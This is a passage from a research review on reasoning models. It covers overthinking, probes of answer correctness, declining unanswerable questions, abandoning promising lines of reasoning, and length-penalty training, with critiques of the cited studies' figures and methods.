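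They tried a simple stopping rule that cut off DeepSeek-R1's responses as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. The rule removed 68% of the words, but accuracy on MATH problems fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before it finishes the calculation. Chen and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy when they trained QwQ to shorten its responses. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 91.0% when the training examples ended at the first right solution, and to 92.8% when the examples kept one check.

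This defense works better for the first check than for the fifth. Suppose 100 of 1,000 first answers are wrong, and each check corrects half of the remaining mistakes and never changes a right answer. The first check then corrects 50 answers, the second 25 and the fifth about 3. Checks that reuse the same method should correct even fewer, because they can repeat the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that the second solution often reuses the method of the first, while the third tends to try a new one.

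Corrections may also matter most on hard problems, where more first answers are wrong, but Kang and colleagues' results support this only in part. Averaged over their eight models, answers improved by about 6 points on OlympiadBench and 4 on MATH-500, but by only 2 on AIME 2025 and less than 1 on AIME 2024. Models may be unable to correct many of their mistakes on the harder AIME problems.

### Whether a model can tell that it is right

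A model can stop at the right time only if something distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one before anyone checks it. This also matters for Zhai and colleagues' explanation of overthinking, which attributes it to rewards that ignore length. In their mathematical model, a problem needs $K$ successful steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and the policy can attempt a step, write filler or stop. They claim that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal, because stopping always leaves some chance of failure.

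The proof doesn't support that claim. It improves a policy by having it continue until it has $K$ successes, which takes at most $K/p$ extra attempts on average, or six when $K=3$ and $p=1/2$. The improved policy always succeeds and has a finite expected length, so it is a counterexample to the theorem. The argument works only for a policy that can't tell when it has succeeded, because then one more attempt might always help. Wan and colleagues' weaker point, that such a reward doesn't discourage filler, still holds.

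In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a model's hidden state whether an answer in its reasoning was right. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the last layer produces at a token. The researchers took it at the end of each part of the reasoning that contained an answer. They tested QwQ-32B and five models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

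The usual score for such a probe is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Scores ranged from about 0.7 on logic puzzles to over 0.9 on AIME problems for the best model. The probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through the reasoning that led to an answer, compared with a peak of 79%. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems worked fairly well on other sets, but poorly on logic puzzles.

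Stopping when the probe was confident enough saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Kang and colleagues used a rule that detected an answer without assessing whether it was right, which saved about as many tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The models and tests differed, but the comparison suggests that the probe's confidence is a useful signal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether they are right but don't use this information efficiently. Models may also carry on because their reasoning sometimes conflicts with a quick initial answer, according to the survey by Hu and colleagues.

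Much of the signal that probes find in hidden states may also be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that saw only eleven features of the writing, such as how often the model checked or backtracked. On hard mathematics problems, the probe scored 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, while the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77, respectively.

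The probe was also poor at detecting the kind of mistake that checking should catch. By restarting the model from many points in each failed response, the team identified cases in which a single step had ruined an attempt that could still have succeeded. For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of these responses as more likely right than wrong. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, because right responses were more common overall and a well-calibrated probe therefore leans toward "right". But none of the individual probes they tested located the ruinous step better than simply guessing a late step based on the response's length.

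Part of a probe's score can also come from recognizing easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions beyond what difficulty already predicted. They could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which is closer to what a model needs to decide whether to keep checking.

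## Trivial questions, and questions that reasoning alone cannot answer

Extra reasoning adds little when a question is trivial, and it can't supply a fact that the question leaves out. Many reasoning models generate long chains of thought in both cases. When a fact is missing, they often invent one and answer anyway.

### Scoring too much and too little reasoning

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) test models on both easy and hard questions in *OptimalThinkingBench*. The easy half has 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects, plus 133 of the easier MATH problems. The general questions ask for a number, a choice among options, a short phrase or an open-ended answer. One asks for the length in centimeters of a one-meter steel rod. Llama-4-Maverick, which doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, generated the general questions, and the team kept only those it answered correctly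 in all eight attempts.

The hard half has 550 puzzles and 60 competition mathematics problems. The team chose tasks for this half on which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with long reasoning beat a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without it by more than 10 points.

On the easy half, a right answer earns less the longer the model reasons. If $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $T_i$ is the number of reasoning tokens, the scoring rule comes to

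$$\text{score}_i=c_i\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{T_i}{1{,}000}\right)$$

A correct answer scores 0.8 if it takes 200 tokens and 0 if it takes 1,000. The overall score is $2EH/(E+H)$, where $E$ is the average score on the easy half and $H$ is the accuracy on the hard half. It stays close to the lower of the two.

| Model | Easy questions right | Reasoning tokens | Easy score | Hard questions right | Overall |
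|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

o3 had the highest score of the 33 models. The scoring is harsh on reasoning, though. The team picked easy questions that a model could already answer without it, so there was little left to gain, and only tokens marked as reasoning count, so working shown in the visible answer is free. Reasoning still raised accuracy slightly. Qwen3-235B spent about 117,000 tokens per extra right answer and Claude Sonnet 4 about 37,000. The second figure is no worse than what Qwen3-8B spent on checking its answers to MATH-500.

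The length of the reasoning often depended on how a question looked. Models wrote more when the answer was a number, even if the question asked for a simple fact, and the extra length did not improve accuracy in four of the five models examined. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B reasoned ten times as long on the easy mathematics problems as on the general questions. This fits the view that models carry habits over from hard problems to easy ones, since a number in the answer makes a trivial question resemble the mathematics used in training.

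All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Even among them, GPT-OSS-120B used less than a tenth as many tokens as Qwen3-235B on easy questions and did slightly better on hard ones, so a model can do well on hard questions without wasting tokens on easy ones.

### Problems with a missing fact

A payphone call lasts 36 minutes, and the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the first 16. How much does the call cost? The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the total can't be calculated without the rate for the first 16, which isn't given. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) takes this problem from a collection that Fan and colleagues built to test whether models notice such gaps.

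Most of the collection comes from grade-school word problems. Fan and colleagues found problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition from each at random, and had people discard any that were still solvable, which left 582 problems. They also deleted a premise by hand from 58 MATH problems, attached the wrong questions to 300 elementary problems (one describes cookies and then asks about pencils), and wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables. A model counted as declining to answer if it identified the gap and then either gave no answer or asked for the missing information.

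These are the results for the grade-school problems. The first two models don't write a long chain of thought.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, fact missing | Declined when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
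| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When the needed fact was missing, the ordinary models wrote slightly less, while the reasoning models wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much. Most of the reasoning models also declined less often than the ordinary models did. But o1 declined more often than any ordinary model, so long reasoning doesn't rule out declining.

The longer responses also contained more hedging. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about ten times as often when a fact was missing, although its responses were only 2.6 times as long. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

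In 95.5% of its responses to the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 included some doubt that the problem was solvable, and this doubt appeared by the second step on average. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the gap but don't "dare" to decline. But a passing doubt is weaker than recognition, and a model that routinely questions whether problems are solvable will do so for some unsolvable ones too.

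In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a model as recognizing a gap only when its response explicitly recognized missing or ambiguous information. On a mixture of mathematics, history, science and medical questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognized the gap 45.3% of the time and declined to answer 18.6% of the time. Nearly every response that declined also recognized the gap, so the model noticed it and answered anyway in about 27% of responses, and never clearly noticed it in 55%. By this measure, failing to notice is the bigger problem. However, the written reasoning may understate what the model has worked out, because according to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), models represent internally whether a problem is solvable even when they don't write it down.

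Warning models that information might be missing seems to reduce the extra length. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave four small reasoning models this warning and told them to stop as soon as possible if information was missing. The models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a gap of only 20%. They mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, so most of the text still came afterward. A separate experiment with 83 people found no reliable difference in the time they spent on answerable and unanswerable questions.

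### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

A missing number is only one reason to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary context or don't make clear what the user wants. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the dog's weight isn't given.

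Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. Reasoning training made the models decline to answer 24% less often on average, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science, which the training emphasized.

Both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning, so the 24% figure isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 is a better test, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made the model decline to answer less often. But for questions that lacked context, the earlier stage of imitating example responses had already sharply reduced how often it declined.

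More reasoning at test time didn't help either. When the team raised the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but it declined one set of unanswerable problems no more often and another set less often. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between training stages, because a model cut off at 512 tokens may decline only because it hasn't finished. Results from changing o1's effort setting were mixed.

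Findings on made-up facts more generally are also mixed. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites one study in which imitation training followed by reinforcement learning reduced them, and another in which reinforcement learning often increased them, even after imitation training.

### Why training discourages declining

The likely cause is that nearly every training question has an answer that a program can check. If Response D in the earlier example had said "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, it would still have scored 0, with an advantage of −1. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining, so training makes declining less likely whenever another attempt at the same question succeeds. If an unanswerable question were in the training set, every response to it would score 0, so training on it would not make declining more likely again.

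The same reasoning could explain the extra length. A problem with a missing fact looks much like a hard problem that the model hasn't solved yet, and continuing to work on hard problems sometimes earned a reward, while giving up never did.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) offers another account, in which a model that answers when it should decline is answering a different question from the one the user asked. A model that applies a 20-cent rate to every minute of the payphone call gets $7.20, which is the right answer to a different problem. This account describes the mistake well and is compatible with the reward-based explanation, since rewards could teach a model to substitute a solvable problem.

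### Adding unanswerable questions to training

If the reward is the cause, rewarding a model for declining unanswerable questions should fix the problem. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. They had o3-mini make some problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key condition, and every question told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

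Despite the instruction, ordinary training nearly eliminated declining. This table compares it with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable:

| Model | Declined unanswerable math, ordinary → mixed | Declined unanswerable factual questions, ordinary → mixed | Accuracy on AMC, ordinary → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
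| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

This is strong evidence for the reward-based explanation, at least for the three larger models. The improvement even carried over to factual questions, which the training didn't include.

Some loss of accuracy is to be expected. If a model thinks a question has a chance $q$ of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability $a$ if it were answerable, declining earns more when

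$$q>(1-q)\,a$$

With $q=0.1$, that means declining whenever $a$ is below about 0.11, so the reward encourages a model to give up on its hardest answerable problems. But some of these losses are probably noise, because AMC has only 40 questions and the smallest model lost 10 points on it while hardly learning to decline mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell only for the Llama model, by 3 points.

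A model trained to say "I don't know" when a question is unanswerable may do so only when the prompt tells it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included this instruction. When the researchers removed it from the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

Gu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, rewarding the models for declining incomplete ones and penalizing them for declining complete ones. The rate of declining rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the first model and from 21.1% to 63.6% for the second. Their average responses to unanswerable questions shrank from 2,606 to 1,765 tokens and from 2,839 to 1,200 tokens, respectively.

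The Qwen model's reasoning also fell from about 44,000 tokens to 34,800 on 450 hard but solvable olympiad-style problems, and the model solved two more of them in at least one of eight attempts. That suggests some of its reasoning on hard problems was the same unproductive hesitation, though the team trained each model only once.

Gu and colleagues got better results still by training the models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The models then declined 88.5% and 72.4% of unanswerable questions, in under 350 tokens on average, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 4 to 5 points.

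### Declining and length can change separately

Li and Gu used only the payphone problem to train Qwen3-4B to decline unanswerable questions. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain if it wasn't. They then trained the original model, without the instruction, to match the copy's next-token predictions on responses that the original had generated. After ten updates, they tested the trained model on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, again without the instruction.

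| Training example | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right | Tokens on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.0% | 90.6% | 4,524 |
| payphone problem, opening rate missing | 86.1% | 87.1% | 2,117 |
| payphone problem, opening rate restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 2,067 |
| a non-mathematical prompt with a gap (average of five runs) | 76.7% | 85.5% | 5,001 |

The last two rows are the most useful for understanding length. Restoring the missing rate shortened the model's responses by more than half but didn't make it decline more often. The non-mathematical prompts made it decline far more often without shortening its responses on average, though length varied widely between those runs. Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar when they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct refusals. The reward improved refusals, but reasoning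 on unanswerable questions only fell from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. A model can therefore learn to stop inventing facts without wasting fewer tokens, or the reverse.

The quick success also suggests that Qwen3-4B already had most of the ability it needed. The instruction alone, with no training, raised the rate of declining to 74.8%. But the choice of example matters. Two other unanswerable problems produced almost no improvement, and the payphone problem gave better overall accuracy than any of the six alternatives that Li and Gu selected with their own scoring method.

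### Have current models improved?

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues reported that the leading open and closed models they tested still answered most incomplete questions. The models declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of these, though they got most complete questions right.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. A model that could tell that the correct option was missing should have declined to answer much more often after the change. The rate of declining rose by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, with an average of about 5, and only the increases for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra were statistically reliable.

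The models differed much more in how often they declined when the correct option was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra almost never declined, the Gemini models declined about 6% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Some newer models are willing to decline but are still poor at telling when they should. This test is harder than spotting a missing number, because the model has to know enough to reject every option. It doesn't show whether newer models waste fewer tokens before they decline.

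### Agents that reason instead of looking

Sometimes the model can get the missing fact by using a tool. An agent that repairs software can open a file or run a test to find out what is wrong, so it needs to stop reasoning and check at the right time.

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. Some agents made long plans but did little. Others issued a series of actions without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or quit because they had predicted the outcome instead of checking it. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate about 3,900 attempts from 0 to 10 for these behaviors, without showing it whether the repair had succeeded.

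Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Among the reasoning models, each additional point was associated with a solve rate about 8 percentage points lower. This doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because smaller models tended to have higher overthinking scores and may also be worse at repairing software.

A comparison within one model is more convincing. o1 at low effort solved 21.0% of the problems in a single attempt. When the team ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% at a cost of $800. A single attempt at high effort solved 29.1% and cost $1,400. The scores do identify worse attempts, but an agent that quits early will usually fail regardless of why it quit, so the scores may reflect failure as much as its cause.

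More reasoning didn't always mean more overthinking in this sense. o1's overthinking score was 2.8 at low effort and 2.4 at high effort, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a long chain of thought. How an agent issues its actions seems to matter more. When o1 at high effort could use its built-in format for calling tools, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of problems it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%.

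## Abandoning promising lines of reasoning too early

Underthinking can happen even in a very long response. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term, describes a case in which QwQ-32B-Preview recognized that two equations described ellipses. This idea would have led to the answer, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens. It then tried 24 more approaches over another 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

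### Counting the switches

Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B find expressions such as "alternatively" in each response and judge whether each marked a real change of approach. They counted the text between two changes as one line of reasoning. On MATH-500, models switched more often on harder problems, as a sensible solver would too.

On AIME 2024, wrong responses had on average 225% more tokens than right ones, but 418% more switches between ideas. That works out to about 37% fewer tokens per switch, so each idea got less development in the wrong responses.

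A model that switches frequently may have found a promising line of reasoning and dropped it, or it may never have found one. To tell these cases apart, the team gave two other reasoning models the problem, the correct answer and a single line of reasoning, and asked whether the line could lead to that answer. A line counted as correct if at least one judge was fully confident that it could. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line, often near the beginning.

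That figure is probably too high. In a test on 55 lines of reasoning that had ended in wrong answers, the judges approved about 18%. If such mistakes were independent, a response with five hopeless lines would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and a response with ten would have an 87% chance. Real mistakes are probably correlated, which would shrink the effect, but it still inflates the figure most for responses that switch often.

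### The underthinking score

The team's score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct line:

$$\xi_{UT}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in wrong response $i$, and $\hat T_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct line of reasoning. If a response has no correct line of reasoning, $\hat T_i=T_i$ and the response scores 0, because the model had no correct line to abandon.

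Response D from the earlier example was wrong and ran to 4,000 tokens. If its first correct line of reasoning ended at token 600, its score is 1 − 600/4,000 = 0.85. Response C was also wrong. If it had no correct line of reasoning, its score is 0, and the average for the two is 0.425.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 58.2% |
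| MATH-500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| GPQA | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 37.0% |

The more accurate model had a worse score on two tests and a better score on AIME, but the AIME score is based on only eight wrong responses. The score also depends on what the model writes after it drops the idea. If D had stopped at token 1,000, it would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.85, despite abandoning the same idea at the same point. Because the score leaves out correct responses, it can't show whether they abandon good ideas just as often.

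### Making switches less likely

Wang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token a raw score, called a logit, which software converts into a probability. Their thought switching penalty lowers the logits of words that signal a switch:

$$\hat z_{t,v}=\begin{cases}z_{t,v}-\alpha & \text{if } v\in\hat V \text{ and } t<\Psi+\beta\\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

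Here $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, $\hat V$ is the set of switching words, and $\Psi$ is the position where the current line of reasoning began. The penalty has strength $\alpha$ and lasts for $\beta$ tokens. The team chose $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=600$ after trying various settings on older AIME problems. With these settings, a 10% chance of writing "alternatively" falls to about 0.55% for the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning, after which the penalty ends.

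These results average 32 responses per problem:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 level 5 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

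Accuracy rose every time, but the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching, the opposite of what you would expect if premature switching were the main cause of wrong answers. Sampling four responses from DeepSeek-R1 and keeping the shortest raised its accuracy much more, to 81.4%, though it took more compute. Prompting the model to finish every idea lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

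*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested the penalty on four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy on mathematics and programming rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points, and response length hardly changed. On AIME 2024, three models improved, but Qwen3-8B fell from 62.1% to 58.3%. The penalty seems to help a little on average, but not reliably.

### When switching is sensible

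A model can't be sure that a line of reasoning is promising, because it doesn't yet know the answer. A judge who has seen the answer may therefore call a switch premature even when the model was right to make it. Suppose the model's current idea has a 10% chance of working and a new one has a 30% chance. The model should switch, even if the current idea would have worked this time.

One way to estimate how likely a line of reasoning is to succeed is to restart the model from the same point several times. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did this from the last sound step before a response went wrong. Restarts reached the right answer on some problems but kept failing on others.

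*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles for which a program can check whether a solution is still reachable. In one, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 3, 3, 8 and 8, a model should drop the idea of starting with 8 × 8, which can't lead to 24. But if it drops 8 ÷ 3 because the result isn't a whole number, it has abandoned the only solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

In one study, a language model translated each step of Qwen3-8B's reasoning into a form that a program could follow. A search for words like "alternatively" had flagged some switches between lines of reasoning as underthinking, but about half of those switches left a dead end. A blanket penalty on such words would therefore discourage sensible switches about as often as premature ones.

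Abandoning a workable branch wasted tokens more than it reduced accuracy. The model typically spent 21% of the response's tokens elsewhere, and it returned to the branch between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the puzzle. The odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times as high as in responses of the same length without such a switch. This may understate the harm, because switching makes responses longer, and comparing responses of equal length hides any errors that the extra length causes.

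The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abandoned promising lines of reasoning at least as often as the 1.7-billion-parameter one. These counts are uncertain because expert reviewers who saw the program's record of the reasoning agreed with only 32% of the steps it flagged as underthinking, and with only 27% of those flagged by the search for switching words.

Models can also switch too little. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model worked through arithmetic problems with altered rules without checking or backtracking. Making it start with "Okay" led to more backtracking and raised performance by up to 60%. According to Hu and colleagues' survey, reasoning models outperform base models mainly by trying more varied approaches rather than making fewer mistakes at each step.

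Even a line of reasoning that was worth trying can do harm if it stays in the text after the model abandons it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that across ten models, the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted wrong answers better than length did. Removing failed branches from the reasoning improved accuracy, which is stronger evidence than the correlation because the edit changed what the model could read. Separate attempts often work better than one long attempt, perhaps partly because a failed branch in one attempt can't influence the others.

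*Re-Search* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes a model's search from outside, through the questions it asks, so the method also works for closed models. The model must work out the main idea of a research paper by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were tested on 200 papers. Most progress came in the first 30 questions, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily after that. Some weaker attempts got stuck on one direction, while others jumped between too many. A rule that always favors persistence would therefore help the attempts that jumped around but hurt the ones that got stuck.

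### Misjudging difficulty

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each question from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR, and ranked them from shortest to longest. R1-Distill was most accurate on its second-shortest responses to MATH problems and its fourth-shortest to grade-school problems. DeepScaleR was most accurate on its shortest responses to MATH problems and its second-shortest to grade-school problems. Accuracy then declined among the longest responses.

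The team says this isolates the effect of length, but the comparison has the same weakness as Gema and colleagues' ranking of five answers by length. Responses were also capped at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of the longest responses probably failed because they reached the cap before finishing.

Su and colleagues then asked whether the models write more when a question is harder. They called a question easy for a model if all ten responses were right, and hard if all ten were wrong. These are average lengths on MATH:

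| Questions | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 1,691 | 2,323 |
| Easy only for DeepScaleR | 2,833 | 4,012 |
| Easy only for R1-Distill | 2,962 | 3,126 |
| Hard only for DeepScaleR | 5,240 | 5,412 |
| Hard only for R1-Distill | 6,646 | 7,387 |
| Hard for both | 5,846 | 6,500 |

Among easy questions, both models wrote more on those that the other model found difficult, so they responded to small differences in difficulty. Among hard questions, however, both wrote less on those that neither could solve than on those that only R1-Distill failed. Shojaee and colleagues saw a similar drop in effort on their largest puzzles.

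Su and colleagues also use the term "underthinking", but for a response that is too short for its question rather than one that drops a good idea. Their evidence for it is fairly weak, because a short wrong answer doesn't show that a longer one would have been right. The model may have lacked the knowledge it needed.

### Teaching models to persist

A more selective remedy is to intervene only when the abandoned idea looks good. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model, trained to score reasoning steps, to rate each line of reasoning as the main model left it. The scoring model didn't see the correct answer. If the score was high, the software deleted the switch to a new idea, added a sentence encouraging the main model to continue with the old one, and let it resume.

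Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points across five models on AIME 2024 and by 10 to 23 points on AIME 2025. Four of the five models also wrote shorter responses on AIME 2024. The gains are uncertain because the improved scores may come from a single attempt at each problem. The paper reports every score as an average over 32 responses per problem, but all ten improved AIME scores equal a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages.

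Peng and colleagues trained models to persist with a line of reasoning. They found the points where a model changed direction and had it continue the line it had just left, while almost completely blocking words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If this continuation reached the right answer, they trained the model to prefer it to what it had originally written after the switch.

Across four models, responses became 19% to 35% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 67.1% to 73.8%. The training used only English mathematics problems, but responses to programming problems and Chinese mathematics problems also got shorter and more accurate.

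Training for persistence could make a model stick with bad ideas, so the team gave two of the models a wrong first line and had them continue. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2% before training, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%, which is good evidence that both could still abandon a bad idea.

The gains may not have come from fixing underthinking. The method doesn't require the original response to have been wrong, so many training pairs may have compared a direct right answer with a wandering one. The preferred text was also usually much shorter. Both differences would teach the model to avoid unnecessary work in general.

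Persistence may also help some models more than others. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that spending extra tokens on developing a few chosen starts mostly helped or had no effect on models trained with instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, but often hurt base models. Base models' responses vary more, and these models may first need to find an approach worth developing.

### Depth and breadth

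The length of a response is roughly the number of lines of reasoning it contains multiplied by their average length. Twelve lines of 500 tokens and three lines of 2,000 both total 6,000 tokens, so a chart of response length during training can't show whether the number of lines or their average length grew. *Think 360°* (2026) makes the same distinction between depth, the ability to follow a long chain of steps without contradiction, and width, the ability to explore and discard competing ideas.

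Each of the three views can explain an increase in breadth. If longer reasoning is the skill being learned, the model may be learning to try more approaches when the first one fails. If the loss is responsible, it favors "alternatively" in failing responses for the same reason it favors "wait" in Response D. If habits spread from hard problems, a tendency to switch approaches that helps on olympiad questions will also add needless second methods to easy ones. Wang and colleagues studied finished models, so their counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require counting lines of reasoning, and the tokens in each, at several points in training, separately for right and wrong responses.

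Length can also grow without adding much of either. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) argues that training should reward longer reasoning because models otherwise get caught in a "Shallow Exploration Trap". But when *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded length in Qwen3 models, the later growth tended to come with more steps that repeated earlier reasoning without making progress.

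## Whether training can shorten reasoning without losing ability

If responses are long mainly because of the training loss, or because of habits learned on hard problems, training should be able to shorten them with little loss of accuracy. Many teams have tried this, usually by further training a model that already reasons at length, with a length penalty in the reward. Responses nearly always get shorter. Accuracy often stays about the same, but when it drops, it tends to drop on the hardest problems. The penalty also isn't always what makes the responses shorter.

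### Designs for a length penalty

The mildest kind of penalty applies only near the length cap. *DAPO* charges nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then a rising amount until the cap at 20,480:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & |o|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<|o|\le 20{,}480\\[2pt] -1 & |o|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

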